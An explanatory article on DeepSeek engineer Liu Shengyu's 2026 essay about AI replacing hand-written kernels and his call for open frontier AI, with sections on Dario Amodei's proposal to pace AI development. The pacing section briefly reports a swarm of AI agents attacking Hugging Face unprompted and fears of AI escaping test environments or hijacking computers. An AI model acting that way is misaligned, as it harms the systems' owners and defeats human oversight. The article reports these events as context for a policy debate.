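# A DeepSeek engineer's case for open AI as a check on monopoly

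## Who is Liu Shengyu, and what are open-weight models?

Liu Shengyu (刘胜与) is a Chinese software engineer at DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that lets anyone download its models. On 14 September 2026, a few days after DeepSeek released a model for which he had written a central piece of code, he published a personal essay in Chinese about losing his craft to AI. In the closing paragraphs, he warned that a few technology companies could keep the best AI for a small minority, and argued that everyone should have open, cheap access to it. He did not trust the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI to provide that.

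### Career

Liu entered Peking University in 2021, in what the Chinese press calls its Turing Class, a selective computer science programme. According to *Liu Shengyu*, a profile on the website of PKUSC, the university's student supercomputing team, he joined the team in his first year, became its captain and represented it at SC23, a large supercomputing conference in 2023 that included a student contest. The profile also lists two projects on running language models efficiently. DistServe, a joint project with the University of California, San Diego, uses separate groups of chips for reading a prompt and writing the answer. swiftLLM is a small open-source program for running models.

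Liu turned down doctoral offers from Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, according to *DeepSeek的“算子仙人”决定和自己的手艺说再见*, a profile in a Hangzhou newspaper (郑, 2026). He gave six reasons on his blog, starting with money. Berkeley would have paid a little over $3,000 a month after tax, and a room in a safe area would have taken at least half of it. He joined DeepSeek in April 2025. He was 23 when the essay appeared, and colleagues had nicknamed him the "kernel immortal" (算子仙人).

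Press accounts of his work there don't quite match that date. 四月 (2026), in *刚写完V4.1主算子就要“转业”？*, credits him with a large part in DeepGEMM, a code library that DeepSeek released in February 2025, two months before he started. 四月 also writes that he joined while still an undergraduate, so he may have contributed before his formal start, or the DeepGEMM credit may be a mistake.

### The companies

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder Liang Wenfeng began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors in 2021 as a side project. Fortune (2025), drawing on the *Financial Times*, quotes a business partner who did not take Liang seriously when he talked about building a cluster of 10,000 chips. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023. Its long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a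 translated interview with Liang, covers both this aim and his preference for open release. DeepSeek seldom speaks in public, so an outspoken essay by one of its engineers was unusual. According to Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, Liang's last public appearance had been a meeting with President Xi Jinping nine months earlier.

Anthropic, an American company headed by Dario Amodei, develops the Claude models. OpenAI, also American, develops ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.

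### Training and inference

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. A program combines them with input text to predict what comes next. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, units about the length of a short word.

Training sets the values of a model's parameters. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its main body, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The software processed these in batches of about 100 million tokens. After each batch, it adjusted the parameters slightly to make the correct next token more probable, making roughly 447,000 adjustments in total. In a second stage, the model practised tasks such as programming and received rewards for success.

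Inference happens after training, when somebody uses the model and its parameters stay fixed. The model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then produces its answer one token at a time (decode). DeepSeek's engineers designed V4.1-Flash to use only a small share of its parameters for each token, 8 billion during prefill and 16 billion during decode. The number of these active parameters largely determines the cost of running the model.

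Both activities need compute, meaning chips and time to run them. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes six because it also involves calculating how to change each parameter. By that rule, V4.1-Flash needs about 32 billion operations to write one token, while its main training run took about 4 × 10²⁴. Inference would match that training total once the model had written about 135 trillion tokens for users. A developer pays for training once per model, upfront, but the inference bill grows with every question users ask.

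The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step Liu worked on. The amount of computation attention needs depends on how long the text is.

### What Liu wrote for V4.1

Attention is the means by which a model brings earlier parts of a text to bear on the token it is processing. Each earlier token leaves behind two lists of numbers in the chip's memory, a key *k* and a value *v*. The current token produces a third list, a query *q*. In the standard form, the weight that earlier token *i* receives is

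*wᵢ* = exp(*q·kᵢ* / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q·kⱼ* / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the lists, and the result is the weighted average Σᵢ *wᵢvᵢ*. In the sentence "The engineer shut the laptop because she was tired", a model processing "she" would typically give a high weight to "engineer".

Full attention compares every new token with every earlier one, and V4.1-Flash accepts up to a million tokens. DeepSeek's engineers therefore split the work into two steps. First, a component called the indexer, which uses little compute, scores the stored entries and picks the 512 it scores as most relevant. The main attention then reads only those and the 128 most recent tokens. With a million tokens, it reads at most 640 entries instead of a million.

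A kernel (算子) is a small program that runs one such computing step on a chip. iFeng's *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026) explains kernel optimisation to lay readers as making the step faster and more efficient. The result should stay the same. A graphics chip can do thousands of multiplications at once but spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the programmer has to decide how to divide the work, which data to keep close to the processing units and when to fetch more. Programmers often fuse several steps into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. The attention kernel in V4.1-Flash, for example, combines the encoding of word positions, the attention calculation and a conversion of the number format.

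Headlines called Liu a "core engineer" of DeepSeek or its "head of kernels", but he described his role more narrowly. He wrote in the essay that the main attention kernels of V4.1 were all his work. In a footnote, which Huxiu's *我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天* (2026) reprints with the essay, he limited this claim to the attention that uses lists of length 512 and added that other colleagues wrote the indexer together with their AI agents. So "core V4.1 developer" means that he wrote the program for one central step. He did not claim to have designed the model, collected its data or run its training.

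The step is still central. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a layout in which 38 of the model's 40 layers read entries selected by an indexer. An indexer runs in only eight of those layers, and the other thirty reuse an earlier selection. The report places the attention kernel in FlashMLA, a code library it credits to J. Li and S. Liu. That library dates from 2025, so the shared credit does not contradict Liu's claim to the V4.1 version.

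### Why a faster kernel makes a model cheaper

Whoever runs a model pays for its chips by the hour, either in rent or in depreciation. The cost of a token is that hourly cost divided by the number of tokens produced in the hour. Suppose attention takes 40% of the time spent on each token, and a new kernel does it in half the time. Each token then takes 80% as long, so the same chips produce 25% more tokens per hour and each token costs 20% less. If attention took only 10% of the time, the same improvement would cut the cost by 5%.

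How much a kernel saves therefore depends on attention's share of the work, which grows with the length of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous generation, says that attention becomes the main computational bottleneck at extreme lengths. Such lengths are common when a model works as an agent, because it has to keep rereading a growing record of files, commands and results.

V4.1 also achieved savings through a redesign, perhaps larger than those from Liu's code. The redesign cut the memory that the model needs for each token of context to 890 bytes, about a quarter of what its predecessor used. It also means that lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per new token by only a quarter. But these savings lower running costs only if a kernel can achieve them in practice, and reading a few hundred scattered entries is awkward for chips that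 work best on long unbroken blocks of data. In a follow-up note, Liu recalled that people had thought this kind of selective attention impossible to optimise well, and that he had enjoyed proving them wrong.

A lower cost allows a lower price but does not force one. The company decides what to do with the difference.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

These terms describe how much of a model its developer hands over.

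The developer of a closed model gives users only the model's output. A law firm that wants Claude to summarise contracts sends them through an app or a programming interface and gets summaries. The parameters stay on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so the firm cannot examine them or keep a copy if Anthropic retires the version it relies on. The most capable models of Anthropic and OpenAI are closed.

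Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. For *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, on two Nvidia B200 chips. They changed how its attention worked so that the model could specify which parts of a text it needed and the indexer would scan only those. They also counted how many positions the indexer scanned at each step; under one variant the total was 3.3 times that of the unmodified model. They could not have done any of this through an app. Because they could also name the exact revision they used, others can repeat the test on identical parameters.

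They could not train DeepSeek-V4-Flash from scratch, because that requires the training data and the full training code. Open source in the strict sense means releasing those too, along with everything else needed to study and rebuild the system. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, come close to this standard. A university group with enough compute could remove all medical text from OLMo's training data, retrain the model and see which abilities disappear. It could also search the data to find out whether the model had been trained on the questions of an exam.

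DeepSeek's models are open-weight. The V4.1-Flash report gives a download address for the parameters, but it describes the training material (web pages, PDFs, captioned images and code from public repositories) without releasing it. DeepSeek, Liu and most of the press still call such releases "open source" (开源). The term fits kernel code, Liu's speciality, better than it fits the models, because DeepSeek publishes the code of kernel libraries such as FlashMLA for anyone to read and reuse.

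Someone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to cover the cost of running it. Even at half a byte per parameter, the main body of V4.1-Flash would take up 276 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory.

### Publication and readership

Liu published the essay on his personal WeChat account, intlsy 的狗窝 ("intlsy's kennel"), under the title 我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天 ("I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday"). It is about 3,000 Chinese characters long. The copy in an article on a Chinese financial news site (龙, *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》*) is time-stamped 00:26 on 14 September 2026. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, a commentary that translates the main passages into English, dates the essay 13 September, which was still the date in America at that time.

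In a follow-up note posted on the evening of 15 September, Liu wrote that the essay had drawn well over 100,000 reads on WeChat, topped the trending list of Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, and set off a discussion on X. The read count is his own figure, which newspapers repeated. He had not expected the attention and thought much of it missed his point. 杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* that he also said the essay gave his personal view and not his employer's. According to Zhang, by 18 September DeepSeek had neither commented in his support nor asked him to take the essay down.

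Huxiu, a Chinese business site, republished the full text on 16 September with Liu's permission. The Spanish news agency EFE issued a report from Beijing dated the next day, and ABC Color published it in Paraguay as *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026).

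## What does the essay argue?

Liu spent most of the essay mourning a craft. His warning about AI companies takes up only about the last 400 of roughly 3,000 characters, though most headlines abroad were about it. WallstreetCN, a Chinese financial news site, reprinted the Chinese text. Zhang translated the best-known passages into English, and the translation differs from the Chinese in places that affect the argument.

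### The end of hand-written kernels

Liu wrote that a year earlier, AI could look up documentation for him and find bugs. Now it could read all the layers of code that run on an Nvidia chip, measure how long each instruction stalled and speed up a kernel without his help. He expected it to write kernels as well as he did within six months to a year. It could finish a file of code in twenty seconds, which was faster than he could.

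He expected to keep his job but thought it would change, because companies that used to need people to write fast kernels now needed people who could get AI to write them. He called his new role "mecha pilot", after the giant piloted robots of Japanese animation. To explain the loss, he described a knitter known locally for making sweaters. Somebody invents a machine that knits as well and much faster. With twenty years of experience, the knitter still gets better results from the machine than the neighbours do, but no longer spends quiet afternoons by the window, knitting by hand and drinking tea.

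Faster kernels speed up the training of new models, so Liu's work was helping AI replace him sooner. He carried on partly because he enjoyed it, as a speedrunner enjoys breaking a personal record in a video game, and partly because he was proud of beating the chip maker's own kernels. More important, he said, stopping would change nothing, because even if he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would advance and make his skill obsolete anyway.

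Liu's reasoning is hard to fault as a description of one engineer's position. It works less well for engineers as a group, because their combined work keeps the race going. Liu seems to have seen this, since he wrote that with everyone so set on destroying themselves, he had to join a cruel arms race. His reasoning also leads to the essay's conclusion that if powerful AI is coming whatever he does, he can still choose which company he helps to build it.

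Before the ending, he worried that students who can get a perfect assignment from an AI in minutes, for pennies, may never learn to design software, and that a poor engineer with AI can produce bad code several times faster than before. He also asked whether power would come to matter more than technical skill or intelligence. He left these questions open, but the one about power leads into his conclusion.

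### The closing argument in steps

Liu's conclusion consists of three short paragraphs. Set out as steps, it runs as follows:

1. As AI develops, society may drift towards one of two extremes, communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city where corporations hold the power.
2. In the *2077* world, a few technology companies control most resources. A tiny minority uses the best AI, and most people have only a feeble one.
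3. To rise in that society, a person first needs the strongest AI. Those at the bottom cannot get it, so the gap sustains itself.
4. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply AI openly and cheaply, and he especially does not want Anthropic to hold the most advanced AI.
5. Frontier AI should therefore go to everyone, openly and cheaply. DeepSeek's open releases may pull the world back a little from the *2077* end.

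Zhang's quotations leave out the third step, in which Liu explains why the gap would last. Her extract ends just before it, with the majority's feeble AI. The omitted sentence is the only one in the closing section that describes a mechanism.

Her translation also includes an aside that is missing from WallstreetCN's reprint. After saying that productivity and living standards would rise under communism, Liu added that he had better stop there, or he might not get past the censors. We know he wrote this because he quoted it himself two days later. He said then that he had stopped because he felt he had too little knowledge and experience to judge communism, and he complained that readers had built theories about Chinese censorship from a few words. His explanation doesn't fit the wording well, though the aside may have been a joke.

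### Are there only two possible futures?

Liu asserted the first step without arguing for it, and softened it with "may". The two extremes are not really opposites as he described them. He described communism by how much people produce and how well they live, but did not say who would own the machines or how people would share the output. He described *2077* by who controls resources and who can use the best AI. A society could match both descriptions if living standards rose sharply while a handful of companies owned almost everything.

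The second step describes the bad outcome more than it argues that the outcome is likely. It also doesn't distinguish control of a technology from permission to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, keep their best models closed but sell access to millions of people. For Liu's fear to come true, the owners would also have to price most people out or turn them away. They might do so because chips are too scarce to serve everybody, or because a company could earn more by using its best model itself than by renting it out. Liu did not mention either possibility.

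He also moved from several companies to one. "A few" technology companies control the *2077* world, but in the next paragraph Liu asked the reader to guess which future would follow if Anthropic held the world's most advanced AI forever. The word "forever" matters a great deal, because the answer would be much less obvious if rivals overtook Anthropic every few months or matched it within a year.

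### How the trap would work

The third step contains a real argument, though Liu gave it only one sentence. It describes a loop that economists call a poverty trap, in which people stay poor because they lack something that only better-off people can buy.

In an illustration with invented numbers, Ana earns $200,000 a year and Ben earns $50,000. The best AI costs $30,000 a year and raises its user's income by 20% annually. Neither can spend more than a fifth of their income on AI, so they would need to earn at least $150,000 to buy the best one. Ana can afford it, but Ben can only afford an AI that raises his income by 2% annually.

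After ten years, Ana earns 200,000 × 1.2¹⁰, or about $1.24 million. Ben earns 50,000 × 1.02¹⁰, or about $61,000. Her income has grown from four times his to twenty times his. At his rate of growth, Ben would need 56 years to reach $150,000.

But Ben would eventually be able to afford the best AI, so in this example he escapes very slowly and is not yet caught in the closed loop that Liu described. To keep the best AI permanently out of his reach, its price would have to rise at least as fast as his income, by 2% a year. A seller could easily raise the price that fast if customers like Ana were growing richer by 20% a year.

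A falling price has the opposite effect. If the best AI became 20% cheaper every year, Ben could buy it after five years. Both incomes would grow at the same rate from then on, so the ratio between them would stop rising, but Ana would keep earning nine times as much as he did.

A $30,000 loan would also free Ben. One year with the best AI would raise his income $9,000 above what he would earn with the weak AI. He would keep that lead afterwards, so he could repay the loan within about four years, ignoring interest. It would also work if an employer or a public library paid for his access.

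The trap is possible only under conditions that Liu did not state. The best AI must stay out of reach as technology improves, and nobody who has it can be willing to lend or share it. People must also need the strongest AI to get ahead, not just a good one. Liu did not discuss the evidence on how prices and access have changed.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI?

Liu offered no support for the fourth step. Instead of citing a price, a policy or an example of either company's conduct, he wrote "Go on, guess", in Zhang's translation, and then said that he did not trust the two companies. Readers who share his distrust will find the step obvious, but the essay gives others no reason to accept it. Liu also did not explain why Anthropic worried him more than OpenAI. In the later clarification he admitted only that he had taken the chance to kick a company he had long disliked.

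Liu could have made the point without naming anyone or judging Anthropic's character. The owner of a closed model can later raise the price or withdraw the model, whatever its present intentions, and people with a downloaded copy do not face that risk. But this argument would apply equally to DeepSeek if it stopped releasing its models, so Liu's contrast between the companies would depend on what each continues to do.

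### The comparison with Hitler

The essay's most quoted sentence comes at this step. Liu wrote that Anthropic having the most advanced AI or AGI would be, "to put it dramatically", no less serious than Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. That phrase is Zhang's translation of 夸张点说, which means roughly "exaggerating a bit". WallstreetCN's copy replaces one character in "Hitler" and one in "atomic bomb" with asterisks, a common way of getting sensitive words past automatic filters on Chinese platforms.

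The sentence compares how serious two events would be, each involving one party getting a decisive technology. Liu did not write that Anthropic shares the Nazis' aims or has committed crimes like theirs, and he did not mention Dario Amodei or any other employee.

Even so, the comparison can't be only about the technology. An atomic bomb in Hitler's hands is frightening because of what Hitler did and wanted to do, so the example also compares Anthropic with a mass murderer. Zhang objects for this reason, calling it abhorrent to compare Hitler with anyone not guilty of crimes against humanity, "let alone someone with a Jewish mother" (Amodei). She adds that Liu probably considered the comparison a fair answer to Amodei's sweeping accusations against the Chinese system.

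The comparison also doesn't support Liu's conclusion well. The Allies responded to the danger of a German bomb by racing to build one first and keeping the work secret, not by publishing a design that everyone could use. If advanced AI really resembles the atomic bomb, the history supports a race in which the right side wins. That is close to the view Zhang attributes to Amodei, who wants democracies to dominate AI, and Liu would disagree only about which side is the right one. To argue for open release, he would need to explain why AI is safer in everybody's hands when the bomb was not.

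### Why the remedy depends on the frontier

The last step combines a moral claim, that everyone should have open and cheap access to frontier AI, with a practical one, that DeepSeek's work helps to bring this about. Liu hedged the practical claim, saying that the work can "perhaps" pull the world back "a little". He did not claim that open models can prevent the *2077* outcome, or that DeepSeek can do it alone. To refute him, a critic would have to show that open release makes no difference at all.

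His reasoning requires more than open release, though. In the third step, people are stuck because they lack the *strongest* AI, so a free but much weaker model leaves them stuck. The table continues the invented example. Ana always has the best AI, while Ben uses the same nearly free open model for ten years.

| Ben's AI | Yearly rise in Ben's income | Ben's income after ten years | Ana's income compared with his | Years until Ben earns $150,000 |
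|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, no open model | 2% | $61,000 | 20 times | 56 |
| Open model far behind the best | 5% | $81,000 | 15 times | 23 |
| Open model close behind | 15% | $202,000 | 6 times | 8 |
| Open model level with the best | 20% | $310,000 | 4 times | 7 |

An open model far behind the best helps Ben, but Ana's lead over him still grows almost as fast as before. A model close behind the best changes his prospects within a decade. Even an equally good model only preserves the original four-to-one gap, because equal tools don't remove Ana's initial advantage.

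If a good model is enough to get ahead, a cheap open model some way behind the frontier could do most of what Liu wanted. But then the trap in his third step is easier to escape than he made it sound. He can't consistently claim that only the strongest AI counts and propose a remedy that works with the second strongest.

The engineer did not claim that DeepSeek already had the strongest model. He opened the essay by praising V4.1 for improving what *small* models can do. By his own description, then, the release that prompted the essay was not the kind of model his conclusion calls for.

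The remedy also deals with only part of the problem. In the second step, companies control most resources as well as the best AI. Releasing a model's parameters gives people the model, but not the chips to run it or a share of the companies' other resources.

### The clarification of 15 September

In his follow-up note, which Huxiu also republished, Liu wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye to the time when he wrote kernels by hand. He said he had not meant to express anxiety about unemployment, "still less" to stress how open DeepSeek was and how unlikeable Anthropic was.

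Much of the note returns to that subject. Before AI agents, Liu typed most of his code himself and enjoyed deciding everything from the layout of a program to the names of its variables. He guessed that programming might one day survive as a pastime, as javelin throwing did after people stopped hunting with spears. Because memories fade, he wrote the essay partly so that he could read it in ten or twenty years and feel again what the work was like.

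The engineer described the essay's last two sections as rambling. He said they contained scattered thoughts from the previous weeks, which he had covered quickly because he was no expert in history or sociology, and that what he had written about communism and *2077* was "not necessarily right". He did stand by his statement that he chose DeepSeek partly to keep the world from turning into *2077*, and by the essay's closing wish, written in English, "May all the beauty be blessed". He said the passage expressed only his personal views and that he might write another essay if he ever thought the question through.

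The engineer was dismayed by the response to his essay. Many commenters on WeChat compared Anthropic's and DeepSeek's attitudes to openness, while people abroad argued about the word "communism". He asked readers to focus more on what the essay was about.

Near the end of the note, however, he wrote that he still believed what he had said about communism and *2077*. He would keep writing kernels and bringing AI agents into the work because he preferred to change himself before others made him obsolete. He also would do so because he hoped that "we", or other AI companies committed to openness and sharing, would build the most powerful AI before "certain companies" did, and would let everyone benefit.

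This position is stronger than the one in the essay, where he wanted everyone to have frontier AI and thought DeepSeek might help a little. He now wanted the open companies to win the race. That fixes the weakness in his remedy, since an open model that leads the field is by definition at the frontier. But it also makes the remedy much harder to achieve and commits him to the arms race he had called cruel. On the other hand, he no longer placed his hope in DeepSeek alone.

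In the note, Liu was optimistic about what AI would be able to do, fairly optimistic about his own place in the future, and pessimistic about whether people would still be able to settle down and do one thing with care. He ended more hopefully, writing that he had buried his talent in yesterday but still had the light of tomorrow to chase.

### What news reports added

Most of the coverage in languages other than Chinese appeared on 16 and 17 September, after the clarification. Some of it kept Liu's emphasis. Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* opened by saying that AI was catching up with his abilities and that he would probably have to change jobs. Much of the rest was about monopoly, a word (垄断) that appears in neither of his texts.

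Liu wrote that a few companies might control most "resources", without specifying which. He did not discuss chips, data centres or investment, name any country, or mention American export controls or any proposal to slow AI down. Journalists added most of these details. *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络*, an article by the Chinese news site Guancha carried by 网易 (2026), described a future in which multinational giants and "capital oligarchs" lock away the largest computing centres and stores of data. WallstreetCN's reporter wrote that Liu had restated a wish to keep a few commercial oligarchs from monopolising core capabilities, but Liu never expressed it in those terms.

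The focus on the United States also came from the reporting. ABC Color ran the EFE report under a headline about the concentration of advanced AI in the United States. Liu had made a slightly different complaint, about two companies that happen to be American. RT en Español's *Ingeniero de DeepSeek advierte sobre el peligro del monopolio de la IA* (2026) went further, reporting that he had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of *trying* to monopolise advanced AI. He had said only that he did not trust them to make it open and cheap, which they could fail to do without trying to monopolise it.

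Headline writers abroad sharpened the Hitler comparison, while reporters in China toned it down. The Korean agency Newspim titled its report *"앤스로픽, 핵무기 가진 히틀러" 中 딥시크 개발자 경고* (2026). The title begins "Anthropic, a Hitler with nuclear weapons", which turns a comparison of two dangers into a description of the company. The Russian site SecurityLab, in *Гитлер с атомной бомбой. В DeepSeek так описали монополию на ИИ* (2026), attributed the comparison to DeepSeek, although the engineer was writing on his own account. In China, iFeng replaced Hitler with "extremist forces" and Anthropic with "a certain closed-source company", and 杨 quoted the sentences before and after the comparison but left it out.

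박 (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*, also made a plain mistake. The article kept Liu's admission that he was exaggerating and mentioned the clarification, but it listed DeepSeek among the few companies whose control he feared, when Liu had presented DeepSeek as part of the answer. Still, a reader could reach the same conclusion by taking the second step of Liu's argument literally, because it doesn't exempt companies for being Chinese or having good intentions.

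A column in DoNews, *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, called open AI the only rope that could pull the world back from *2077*, but Liu had qualified this claim with "perhaps" and "a little". The columnist also said Liu was attacking a "slow-down consensus" between Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. 장 (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "앤트로픽 AI 독점, 나치 핵무기 선점과 같아"*, likewise contrasted the essay with Anthropic's call for slower development and its support for chip controls on China. Liu mentioned neither the slowdown nor chip controls, but both were in the news when the essay appeared.

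## Was the essay a reply to American calls to slow AI down?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Liu's essay appeared little more than a day later, and some journalists presented it as a reply. Liu mentioned neither Amodei nor a slowdown, so his text doesn't directly support that reading. But the two men disagree about who should have the most advanced AI, and a slowdown could affect who gets it.

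### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow down enough to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so. He called this "pacing" and stressed that training would continue.

Others had asked for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thought that made little sense then, because the models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become drastically faster. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking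 computers.

His plan began with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would get the same kind of access as employees at each leading company so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by 龙, describes a CBS interview in which Amodei compared the evaluators to food inspectors. Asked whether inspectors could keep up with such fast technology, he answered that the inspectors could tell companies what speed they were able to keep up with, and that this might help set the limit.

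He also wanted leading companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances. 新智元's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026) explains how a capability checkpoint might work. Once a model could break out of most isolated test environments, then before making the model more capable, its developer would have to show that it would not escape or seize other computers. The companies might also limit training compute, or the speed at which they use AI to do AI research.

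Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking antitrust law, because cartels work the same way. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver for this reason. The waiver is the part of his plan closest to what Liu feared, since a few companies would decide together how fast everyone's AI improves. Amodei told CBS that the government would have to be involved.

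Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The easiest version would ban plainly dangerous uses such as biological weapons. A harder one would cap the speed of AI-driven AI research worldwide.

### China and the chip lead

Amodei thought democracies could slow AI down only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones. His reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), was that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that Chinese developers might lose control of their models, and that if they did not, China could dominate democracies militarily.

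Invented numbers can illustrate this limit. Suppose American companies need 18 months at full speed to build some dangerous system and Chinese companies need 24. The Americans can then spend six extra months on safety without being overtaken. If chip export restrictions delay the Chinese companies to 36 months, the Americans have 18 extra months.

Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with chip restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he described the plan's international part as pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic had argued for such controls before. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In May 2026, Anthropic described two possible versions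 of 2028, one in which America tightens the controls and keeps its lead in compute, and another in which it does nothing and Chinese companies catch up.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) had already called it incoherent to seek China's cooperation on AI while denying it chips. The two policies are compatible on timing, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown, but the combination is weaker as diplomacy. China would have to accept a limit on its progress from the same country that restricts its chips, and it might reasonably suspect that both measures have the same purpose. Anthropic took the opposite view in its 2028 scenarios, writing that an American lead would make successful safety talks with China more likely.

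### How other American leaders responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed publicly on the day the essay appeared. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes him as saying "we need to pace the frontier" and reports his promise that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that he expected the change to have some downside but thought it worthwhile. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

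The idea of slowing AI down predated that weekend. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. In early September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), published the day before Amodei's essay.

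The Trump administration was less receptive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's view: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

### Could Liu have been answering Amodei?

Liu had time to read about the proposal. 新智元's Chinese summary went online at 07:40 Beijing time on 13 September, almost 17 hours before the time stamp on his essay. An AI engineer in Hangzhou could easily have seen it or heard colleagues discussing it.

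But the essay had another obvious occasion, since DeepSeek had just released the model containing his kernels, and most of the text is about what AI was doing to the craft of writing them. He said afterwards that the closing sections collected thoughts from the previous weeks, and admitted that his dislike of Anthropic was much older. Amodei's essay may still have prompted him to publish that night, or to single out Anthropic, but the dates alone are not enough to establish either.

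Not every reporter drew the connection. 박, for one, covered the essay and the clarification without mentioning Amodei's proposal.

Liu's account of his own work makes him an odd opponent of pacing. He thought slacking off would be pointless because other companies would carry on, and he felt forced into a cruel arms race. The Treasury used the same reasoning to reject a pause. A binding agreement among all the companies is meant to solve this problem by letting each slow down without losing ground to the others. Liu did not consider one. In his note of 15 September, he hoped instead that companies committed to openness would build the most powerful AI first. That hope conflicts with Amodei's wish to keep America ahead, but both men wanted their own side to lead.

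### Does a joint slowdown protect the leader?

Commentators drew on both essays to argue against pacing. They said that if the leading companies agreed to slow down, everyone behind them would be stuck there.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic would benefit from the slowdown it wants because it is winning the race. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was beating OpenAI. Amodei's wording partly supports this criticism, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

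Whether pacing protects a leader depends on who slows down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's best model scores 100 on an ability test and a follower's scores 70. Both normally gain ten points a month, so the follower is three months behind. The table shows their positions after six months.

| Who slows down | Leader's score | Follower's score | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's score |
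|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 160 | 130 | 3 months |
| Only the leader, to half speed | 130 | 130 | None |
| Both, to half speed | 130 | 100 | 6 months |

A joint slowdown leaves the gap in ability at 30 points but doubles the time needed to close it. That benefits a company selling access to its best model, even if the company supported the slowdown only for safety reasons.

A checkpoint works differently from a speed limit. If each company has to spend four months on safety tests when it reaches 120 points, the follower catches up while the leader is testing, then falls three months behind again during its own tests. The follower gains only if it finishes its tests faster than the leader did, for instance by reusing methods the leader has published.

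These calculations apply to DeepSeek only if it is part of the agreement. Amodei's plan for coordination among companies covers democratic countries, so Chinese companies could continue at full speed, as in the table's second row. Leavy (2026) attacks the plan for that reason in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The third row would apply to DeepSeek only under a global agreement that China accepted. Chip restrictions, however, already hold DeepSeek back. The charge that pacing locks out followers is therefore stronger for a small American company than for DeepSeek, and Liu's defenders would have a better case against the export controls.

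In August, Amodei had answered a similar accusation, that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes his reply that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Rules that apply only to models above a high level of ability would fit that description, because small companies' models would not reach that level.

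### Would the time make AI safer?

The main defence of pacing is that reducing the risk of a disaster matters more than market position. Amodei thought that an extra year or two spent making models do what their developers intend could greatly reduce that risk. He argued that researchers could use the time well because current models finally behave in ways worth studying. If he is right, a slowdown could be worthwhile even if it helped Anthropic.

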